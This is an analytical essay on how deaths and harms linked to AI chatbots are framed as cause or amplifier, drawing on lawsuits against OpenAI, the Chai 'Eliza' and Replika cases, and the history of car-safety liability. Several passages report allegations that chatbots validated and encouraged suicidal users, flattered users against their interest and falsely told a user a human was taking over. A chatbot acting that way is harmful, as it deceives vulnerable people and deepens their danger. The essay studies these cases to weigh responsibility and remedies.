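# Cause or Amplifier: How the Framing of AI Deaths and Harms Shaped Company and Government Responses

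## How naming a cause assigns responsibility

When someone dies or comes to serious harm after using an AI system, the company, the family, doctors, courts and lawmakers often disagree about the cause. Most recent cases involve chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, sometimes for months. Families have sued chatbot makers over suicides, self-harm and violence, and state attorneys general have since sued too. Similar disputes arose before AI, when carmakers spent decades blaming drivers for deaths that safety campaigners blamed on vehicles. Some of the argument is about facts, such as what a chatbot wrote or what its maker knew. But much of it is about how to describe facts that nobody disputes. In most cases, the description people accept largely determines who they think should pay and what they think should change.

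Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". If they are right, OpenAI should redesign the product and pay damages.

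OpenAI responded in November that the boy's death was due to his "misuse" of the system and was "not caused" by the chatbot, as Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*. On that account, the product doesn't need fixing, but people should use it differently and parents should perhaps supervise teenagers more closely.

The two sides' claims can be combined into a third description, that ChatGPT worsened a danger that was already there. OpenAI's filing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), cites Raine's own statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The parents allege, as Courthouse News reported, that ChatGPT worked to "continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". For someone who accepts both claims, the obvious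 remedy is to find the users at risk and make the chatbot behave differently with them, while leaving it much as it is for everybody else. Neither side argues this in court. OpenAI uses the earlier distress to dispute causation, and the parents treat the validation as the defect.

### Frames and causal stories

Communication scholars call such descriptions frames. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) says that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames define problems, diagnose causes, make moral judgments, including about who is to blame, and suggest remedies. The cold war frame in American news did all four. Journalists picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A frame can also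 be a single word. With "misuse", OpenAI located both the problem and its cause in a user's conduct and passed a mild moral judgment.

The facts a frame leaves out matter as much as those it includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72% chose one programme when it was described as saving 200 people for certain, but 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. In the Raine case, talk of misuse draws attention away from what the chatbot wrote back, while talk of design choices draws attention away from the years before Raine used ChatGPT. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text, including any discussed below, may not influence the audience, because people bring ideas of their own.

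In a 1989 article in Political Science Quarterly, the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted causal stories, or explanations of public problems, by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result. In an accidental story, such as one about a flood, nobody did either. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly did harm. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of the danger. In an inadvertent story, people act on purpose but get consequences they did not want. In a mechanical story, the harm comes from something without a will, such as a machine that people built or programmed to behave in a certain way, or from people who carry out someone else's will automatically.

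A fatal chatbot conversation can be described as a tragedy of illness, a side effect of training a model to please its users, or the result of a release that executives knew to be unsafe. A mechanical explanation, in which the product did what it was built to do, seems to suit software, and the Raines' lawyers came close to it when they wrote that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". But that explanation doesn't establish what the designers intended. A company can want long, agreeable conversations without wanting anyone to die, and much of the litigation is about how far its responsibility for those conversations extends to the deaths.

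The evidence is mixed on whether the story told about a cause decides the policy. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, found that the one AI-specific remedy the state had enacted dealt with a harm that had an intentional offender and a named victim. For exclusion from technology, which has no perpetrator, officials offered programmes such as literacy training. This fits Stone's scheme, although the study covers only one state. *Measles, Media and Memory* provides evidence against the scheme. It found that American newspaper stories about measles moved over the decades from accidental causes to inadvertent ones, and then to people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associated intentional stories with conservatives, yet vaccination policy over the same period grew more liberal, with a larger federal role. A claim that a frame led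 to a law therefore needs more support than the fact that the frame came first.

The way news covers a problem can also affect whom people blame for it. Shanto Iyengar, another political scientist, distinguished episodic news, which follows a particular person or event, from thematic news, which covers trends and conditions. *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) describes experiments in which viewers of episodic reports tended to hold individuals responsible for problems such as poverty, while viewers of thematic reports looked more to society and government. The strength of the effect varied by issue. Reports of chatbot deaths are nearly always episodic, with one teenager and one set of chat logs. Iyengar's findings suggest that this should encourage people to blame the user, but the reports also feature the chatbot and the company behind it, so people may hold either of them responsible instead.

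Before most of the lawsuits, the press covered risks from people's interaction with AI less than most other AI risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found this in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which analyzed 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious actors and misuse, and left-leaning outlets to socioeconomic and environmental harm. These emphases left little room for harm to lonely users from agreeable chatbots.

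### Blame and the company's reply

Legal judgments of causation draw on common sense, so it is useful to know how people without legal training divide responsibility between a user and an AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about a bank hack and rated how much each party caused it, from 0 to 100. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the bank, the AI scored 80.4 on average and the user 42.2. When the user also specified hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62.2. Another version added the developer, whom participants also rated highly. Including the developer lowered the ratings for the user but not for the AI.

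A defendant therefore has reason to describe a chatbot as carrying out its user's wishes, while a plaintiff has reason to describe it as taking the initiative and to keep attention on its developer. How far the results apply to a suicide is unknown, because the experiment's story concerned theft and spelled out exactly what each party had done.

People also separate cause from blame. *Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology* asked residents of a rural community to rate both, from 0 to 9, for earthquake damage. Nature scored 7.5 as a cause and 5.5 for blame, while building firms scored higher for blame (5.6) than as a cause (4.6). The builders had worsened a danger they did not create, which is roughly the position of a company whose product deepens a user's existing distress. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* offers a reason for the gap. Formal measures of causal responsibility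 count how many circumstances would have to change before one party's action made the difference. They leave out what that party intended or foresaw, and judgments of blame depend heavily on both. A company that persuades people it was only a minor cause may still be blamed if they think it saw the harm coming.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarises Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, in which an organisation's choice of response depends on how much responsibility the public attributes to it. Deny strategies include denial, attacking the accuser and scapegoating. Diminish strategies are excuses and justifications, and rebuild strategies are apology and compensation. Under the theory, an organisation that looks like a victim of events can use deny strategies, but one that could have prevented the crisis should use rebuild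 strategies.

Coombs meant this largely as advice to managers, so it predicts behaviour only as far as managers take it. A lawsuit gives them a reason not to take it, because once a family has asked a court to hold the company fully responsible, an apology can look like an admission. The pressure to deny is then strongest in the cases where the theory recommends repair. OpenAI's conduct on 25 November 2025 fits this mixture of denial and repair. The company denied causation in its filing in the Raine case and published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised "care, transparency, and respect". A company can change a product while its lawyers deny that the product was at fault, so a denial in court is weak evidence about what engineers are doing.

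### Five frames

Five frames recur in disputes over AI harm.

| Frame | The claim | Who typically uses it | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral-tool | The technology did nothing wrong in itself; the harm came from the user, from misuse or from circumstances | Companies in their defence | Usage rules, user education, action against offenders |
| Amplifier | The technology worsened a vulnerability or intention that was already there | Clinicians and researchers, some companies and plaintiffs | Detecting users at risk, less validating replies, referral to human help |
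| Defective-product | The maker's design choices made the product unreasonably dangerous, and this caused the harm | Families and their lawyers | Redesign and damages |
| Failure-to-act | The company knew of a specific danger and did not warn anyone or intervene | Victims of violence and their relatives | Monitoring, and a duty to alert someone |
| Deception | The company told the public its product was safe when it had reason to know otherwise | State attorneys general | Penalties, disclosure, corrected claims |

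Parties combine different accounts of cause and responsibility. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a 2026 suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had. He describes ChatGPT as an amplifier but blames a lack of safeguards, which is a complaint about the product. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a ChatGPT user who died by suicide, went further. According to a client alert from the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they allege that OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide through ChatGPT's design, that the design was defective, and that the chatbot displayed a false message about handing the conversation to a human. The last allegation is close to a deception claim.

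The same person may choose different frames for different audiences. In court, the Raines alleged defects and missing warnings. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to senators after a hearing on chatbots, Matthew Raine asked for disclosure: "Transparency and accountability must be the rule, not the exception".

A company's reply usually follows the way the accusation against it is framed. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That response denies knowledge and duty, the two things a failure-to-act claim needs.

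State attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection law, bring most of the deception suits. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI consists of the words "Not so", and the complaint's first footnote cites the company's page on parental controls. In October 2026, eight more attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI over a range of alleged violations (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

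### How an amplifier can be a cause

"It caused the death" and "it only amplified a problem" can both be true, though they sound like alternatives in public argument. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 vulnerable people would come to harm in a year without some product, and 25 would with it. Among 10,000 other people, 1 would come to harm either way. The product is a pure amplifier because it adds no risk for anyone who was not already vulnerable, but it also causes 15 additional people to come to harm.

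In the vulnerable group the relative risk, the rate with the product divided by the rate without it, is 25/10 = 2.5. The excess fraction is the share of harms among exposed people that exceeds what would have happened anyway:

(2.5 − 1) / 2.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

On the simplest reading, 15 of the 25 people would have been unharmed without the product. For those 15, the product is a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, even if other causes were also needed.

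The harms also depended on vulnerability. Among people who use the product, 25 in 10,000 vulnerable people come to harm, compared with 1 in 10,000 others, so the same arithmetic attributes 24 of the 25 harms, or 96%, to vulnerability. Added to the product's 60%, that makes 156%. The total can exceed 100% because a harm that needed both causes counts once for each. Proof of a user's earlier distress therefore does not by itself reduce the product's share. A company could also truthfully say that 9,975 of every 10,000 vulnerable users came to no harm, but that would not reduce the share either.

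The 60% can be read as the probability that the product caused the harm in one particular case only if the rates are accurate and four other assumptions hold. American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Because a relative risk above 2 gives an excess fraction above 50%, some courts have used a relative risk of 2 as a threshold in cases about toxic exposure.

- The people with and without the product are otherwise alike. If people turn to a chatbot because they are already getting worse, some of the 15 extra harms come from the decline, and 60% is too high.
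- The product never prevents a harm. Suppose it saves 5 of the 10 people who would have come to harm and harms 20 who would have been fine. The totals are still 10 and 25, but the product has now caused 20 of the 25 harms, or 80%.
- The product does not simply bring harm forward. If someone would have come to harm in December and the product made it happen in March, the yearly count stays the same although the product contributed. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in 1988 that an excess fraction can understate causation for this reason.
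- The person in the case resembles the group average. Chat logs and medical records may put an individual well above or below 60%.

The figure could therefore be too high or too low. Companies benefit if the first assumption is false, because the figure would then be lower. Plaintiffs benefit if the second or third is false, but to argue against the second they would have to concede that the chatbot helps some people.

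### The minimum of law

A judge or jury decides whether a plaintiff has proved the elements of a claim, not which frame is most apt, and so far plaintiffs have mostly used old claims. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) lists strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death among the familiar doctrines that plaintiffs are applying to conversations with chatbots. Raine and Raine (2025), in *Complaint*, pleaded design defect and failure to warn twice each, once in strict liability and once in negligence. Strict liability requires a plaintiff to show that the product was defective, but only negligence requires showing that the maker was careless.

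A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes every unit unsafe. Courts commonly ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a feasible alternative design would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. Failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. A product can lack a needed warning even if its design has no fixable flaw, so plaintiffs tend to claim both.

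Misuse is a defence to such claims, but in many states it succeeds only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen what the user did. A breach of the terms of use does not settle the matter if the company expected people to breach them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's list of possible causes: "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Of these, unforeseeable use probably matters most, and it is hard to argue that a company could not have foreseen teenagers confiding in a chatbot.

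Causation normally requires a but-for cause, meaning one without which the harm would not have happened. California, where the Raines sued, tells juries to look for a substantial factor, which must contribute to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way but need not be the only cause. A factor generally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. A pure amplifier can pass this test. Under another old rule, a defendant takes the victim as it finds them, so a person who negligently injures someone with a thin skull pays for the whole injury, even if a sturdier person would have been unhurt. This rule stops a defendant from using the victim's fragility to reduce the damages, but the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant did something wrong and that this contributed to the harm.

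Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, and it has protected social media companies from many suits over what their users post. Chatbot companies have a harder time claiming this protection because a chatbot composes its own replies. Plaintiffs make it harder still by attacking the product's design instead of any particular sentence. When a state sues for deception, its attorney general generally has to show that the company misled consumers, but does not have to prove that the product caused anyone's death.

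### When a safety change counts as durable

Companies can respond to any of the five frames within days, with an announcement or a new setting, but it takes much longer to find out whether the response did any good. A durable safety improvement is a change that stays in force for at least a year or into the next model generation, is hard to reverse, and has been shown by independent evidence to reduce harmful behaviour or harm.

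The first condition mentions model generations because chatbot makers replace their models often, and a new model may not keep behaviour that engineers trained into the old one. Reversibility depends largely on who can undo the change. A company can withdraw a voluntary setting overnight, but a court order or statute binds it until a judge or legislature acts. *Between Niti and Nyaya* compared rules on government use of AI and found that administrative routes to redress came quickly but were easy to revoke, while statutory ones were slow but lasted. Even so, the European Union has postponed its obligations for stand-alone high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and Colorado has replaced its AI law.

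The demand for independent evidence is the hardest to meet. Popchanovska and colleagues, who classified thousands of media reports of responses to AI incidents, warn that a report of a response does not establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked. Testing by outsiders can quickly show that a response does not work. In his answers to the senators, Matthew Raine cited Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post*, who reported in October 2025 that he had broken ChatGPT's new parental controls in minutes.

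## Driver error or defective car, 1965 to 2025

People argued over whether to blame a product or its user long before chatbots, and for cars there are enough records to see how the dispute turned out. For decades, American carmakers and the safety groups they supported attributed road deaths mainly to bad driving, which a popular joke blamed on "the nut behind the wheel". Their remedies were driver education, policing and better roads. This was a neutral-tool frame, and it had a good deal of truth in it. As recently as 2019, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told the US Senate that the large majority of road deaths "can be directly linked to human error".

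The lawyer Ralph Nader opened *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) with the Chevrolet Corvair, arguing that its rear suspension could make drivers lose control. The book's more lasting argument concerned the "second collision", in which a car stops suddenly and the people inside keep moving until they hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. This argument allowed for driver error, because the maker had chosen what the driver's chest would hit even if the driver was entirely to blame for the first collision.

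General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to write safety standards for new vehicles. Econlib, an economics website, lists the features that soon became mandatory: seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. Of these, only the brakes help prevent crashes, while the rest help people survive them, whoever was at fault.

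The Corvair was a weak example. In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that grew out of the act, concluded that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. By then most of the first standards had been in force for four years, and their value did not depend on whether the Corvair was defective.

Courts were slower to agree that carmakers had to design for crashes. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that makers had no duty to design cars for collisions, because colliding was not a car's intended purpose. Another appeals court disagreed two years later in *Larsen v. General Motors*. Erling Larsen had been driving a Corvair when a head-on collision thrust the steering column into his head. He claimed that the column had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. The court reasoned that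 makers can foresee collisions, so they must take reasonable care to avoid adding needless danger when one happens. Lawyers call this duty crashworthiness.

Crashworthiness is in effect an amplifier claim that courts enforce. Under *Larsen*, the maker pays for the injury beyond what the crash would have caused anyway. If a driver would have broken an arm in any case but the steering column also fractured the driver's skull, the maker pays only for the skull fracture. The rule is harder to apply to a death, because a death can't be divided into the harm from the crash and the harm added by the design. Courts have disagreed about whether the family or the maker must then prove what would have happened with a better design.

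### Lives saved and riskier driving

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA, estimated that such technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Nobody can count these lives directly, so Kahane worked backwards from the deaths that occurred. NHTSA had already estimated how much each technology reduced the risk of death compared with vehicles built just before its introduction. For each fatal case in the national crash records, Kahane identified the equipment in the vehicle and calculated how much higher the risk would have been without it. For example, if a device halves the risk of death, each death in a vehicle that has it implies that the device saved roughly one other person.

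Over the same period, the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. By Kahane's estimate, better vehicles contributed about as much to this fall as everything else combined, including safer roads, better emergency medicine, less drunk driving and fewer young drivers. Better vehicles alone would have cut the rate to 44% of its original level, and the other changes alone would have cut it to 43%. Together they cut it to about 19% (0.44 × 0.43).

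The gains came slowly. In 1975, nine years after the act, vehicle risk was still more than 90% of its original level, partly because many older cars remained on the road. The only abrupt improvement came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws made people wear the belts already in their cars. Belt use rose from less than 15% in 1983 to over 80% by 2007, according to *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024). Much of the benefit of requiring manufacturers to install belts therefore depended on later laws requiring people to use them.

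Simons and colleagues extended the estimate to 2019 and put the total at more than 860,000 lives saved since 1968. They attributed 552,174 of these, or 64%, to the federal standards and the rest to equipment that makers adopted voluntarily. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, which announced the research, credits the standards with all 860,000. The smaller number is the right one for judging regulation. Simons and colleagues estimated that the standards cost $586 billion and brought benefits of about $10.9 trillion, including the value of quality of life. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) notes that some mandated technologies did not reduce deaths.

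These estimates come from the agency that writes the standards, and they assume that drivers behave the same in the vehicles being compared. The economist Sam Peltzman had attacked that assumption decades earlier in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), arguing that drivers take more risks when accidents are less harmful to them. On this account, regulation saved some people inside cars, but riskier driving killed more people outside them, and total deaths did not fall. Peltzman told the Chicago Booth Review (2016) that a research assistant assigned to estimate the rules' benefit "couldn't find any". Such an offset is arithmetically possible, since a 25% rise in crashes would cancel the benefit of a device that cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 20% (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

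Other researchers questioned whether riskier driving had offset the benefits of safety regulation, as Peltzman claimed. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which belts and safer designs substantially reduced occupants' deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found that they were unstable and that his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset.

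The idea that drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risks still has some support for particular devices. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observed that most earlier tests had found some offsetting but had relied on aggregate data. Using data on individual drivers, they found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips.

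A complete offset over the whole period is hard to believe. Driving would have had to become about 2.3 times as dangerous (1/0.44) to cancel the improvement in vehicles, yet Kahane's factor for everything else, which would include reckless driving, fell by more than half. But that calculation covers only people inside vehicles, and Peltzman was also concerned with pedestrians. More than 7,000 pedestrians still die each year, and NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025 (Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026).

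### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Automation made it less clear whether the driver or the car was responsible for a crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Soon afterwards, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

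The NTSB looked further into the car and the company. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's sensors detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

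NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the failure of the operator, Vasquez, to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The report also cites the pedestrian, Herzberg, for crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

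Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Uber changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. That year prosecutors charged Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

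*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines a moral crumple zone as a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but here the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology is protected. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, for example, headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank. Research on pilots helps explain why relying on people to supervise automation fails. People pay less attention as automation does more, and then have to take over when the situation is hardest to handle.

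Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after highly publicised accidents. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but the danger emerged slowly, and inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. The Tempe crash was public at once, with video of the operator looking down. The concept fits the crash only in part, because Vasquez did neglect her job, as the NTSB found after a long investigation. But Uber had given her alone a task that people are known to do badly, and only she ended up with a criminal record.

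### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla sold a similar division of labour to the public. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay attentive and remains responsible. In 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the road. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, but said it had not ruled one out. It also reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed the steering feature. A consulting firm later obtained the data and showed that, for most of the cars, it lacked the mileage figures needed to calculate this.

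The NTSB reached a different conclusion about the same crash later in 2017. It blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's overreliance on automation, and also a design that let a driver disengage for long periods. NHTSA came closer to that view after 2021, when it began investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, although it did not agree with the regulator's analysis. Misuse is the usual defence to a defect claim, but the recall notice described the defect itself as Autopilot controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

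The remedy, a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks, reached two million cars within days. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. It noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. That inquiry was still open in late 2025. The recall was quick, but it was also partly reversible and unproven, which are two of the weaknesses that keep a change from being a durable safety improvement.

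A jury then examined one crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla blamed driver error. Tesla also argued that McGee had overridden Autopilot with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

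In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Jurors first decide whether a defect contributed to the harm and whether the driver's carelessness did. They can answer yes to both, because a harm can have more than one but-for cause. The crash would not have happened if McGee had watched the road, and it might not have happened if the car had blocked Autopilot there or kept his attention on the road. Jurors then assign percentages, which must add up to 100 because they are used to divide the damages.

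The jury set compensation at $129 million and found Tesla 33% at fault, which made its share about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks this down into $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla would pay in full because they punish a defendant's own conduct. Tesla therefore faced a total of about $243 million. It had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

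Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber's own brief, co-signed by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposes what it calls a duty to adopt non-standard car features. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, or about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Florida's attorney general is also suing OpenAI, alleging that it deceived the public about safety.

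Driver error is also still a good explanation for some crashes. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who hit a Texas family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman, had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### From cars to conversations

If chatbot cases go the way of car cases, proof of misuse will often reduce a company's share of the blame without removing it, especially where the company could have foreseen the misuse. A regulator's early decision not to act will settle little, since the Autopilot recall came nearly seven years after the first inquiry closed. People will tend to blame the person closest to the harm before anyone has examined the design. The largest safety gains will probably come from mandatory minimum standards for every maker and rules that change how people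 use the product. It is less clear how much lawsuits added to the standards for cars, and some economists doubt that product liability does much for safety.

Peltzman's objection may also apply to chatbots. A parent who trusts a chatbot's parental controls may supervise a child less, just as a driver with better brakes may go faster. A company's count of families that have switched on the controls does not show whether this happens.

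The analogy is weak in several places. A steering column injures a driver by physical force, whereas a conversation contributes to a suicide through what a person believes and decides. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the chain of causation. Chatbot companies can also argue that their product's output is speech. Courts have had to address that issue in cases about social media design, but it never arises with a dashboard.

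The victims' roles also differ. Herzberg and Benavides were bystanders, so a court could hold the operator partly responsible without blaming the person who died. When a chatbot user dies by suicide, the victim is the user, so dividing fault as the Florida jury did could mean assigning a percentage to a dead teenager. The family's lawyers have good reason to focus on the product's design, and a company may hesitate to ask a jury to blame the victim even if the law allows it.

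The most serious difference between cars and chatbots may be how well their harms can be measured. Kahane could draw on a national census of fatal crashes, estimates of miles travelled and records of the equipment in each vehicle. No public equivalent exists for chatbots, and most of the relevant conversations are stored on company servers. Engineers can also crash the same model of car repeatedly under the same conditions. One federal standard allows the steering column to move no more than 127 millimetres towards the driver in a 30 mph test crash. No comparable limit exists for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. A chatbot that passes a short test may also behave differently after months of conversation with one person.

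## The first chatbot deaths and Character.AI, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023 a Belgian father of two in his thirties, who had become increasingly anxious about the climate, died by suicide after confiding for six weeks in "Eliza", a chatbot on an app called Chai. His was the first death that the press widely linked to a chatbot. The newspaper *La Libre* reviewed the chat logs. According to a summary of the logs by The Markup (2023), an American news site, the man came to believe that Eliza could solve the climate crisis and offered to sacrifice himself if it would take care of the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him.

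Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* quotes his widow as saying, "If it wasn't for Eliza, he would still be here." Her claim that the chatbot was a but-for cause of his death could be true even though his anxiety came first. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the death "a grave precedent".

Chai's founders were unusually frank about their part. They had further trained GPT-J, a free model from the research group EleutherAI, on human feedback. In a Vice report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, one founder said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. Families' lawyers later made much the same argument about other chatbots. The founders may have conceded so much because they were talking to reporters and not answering a lawsuit.

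The founders' fix addressed only part of the problem they had described. Chai added a notice with crisis information under risky conversations, but the founders did not announce that they would make the model less emotional or engaging. Vice's reporters could still get the app to produce dangerous material about suicide. Chai made the change voluntarily, and no regulator or court appears to have required the company to keep it.

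Italy had already acted against a different companion chatbot, Replika, although nobody had linked it to a death. *Italian DPA Clamps Down on 'Replika', An AI Conversational Agent* describes the app as a "virtual friend" that users can set up as a friend, partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's American maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites press reports of tests on the app. In a later decision the Garante said again that it had acted because of possible breaches of data protection law and concrete risks to minors, including replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, presented the problem as unintended use, telling reporters that the company had never intended Replika for erotic role-play.

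The order was legally binding, and the Garante did not have to prove that Replika had injured anyone. The Garante let the service resume that June on conditions that included age checks. Luka had meanwhile removed erotic role-play for everyone, then restored it for existing users within about two months. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*, Luka had no age checks before the 2023 order, although it said it excluded minors. The checks it added were still "deficient in several respects" two years later. Luka challenged the fine in court. In its press release on the fine, the Garante also announced a new inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

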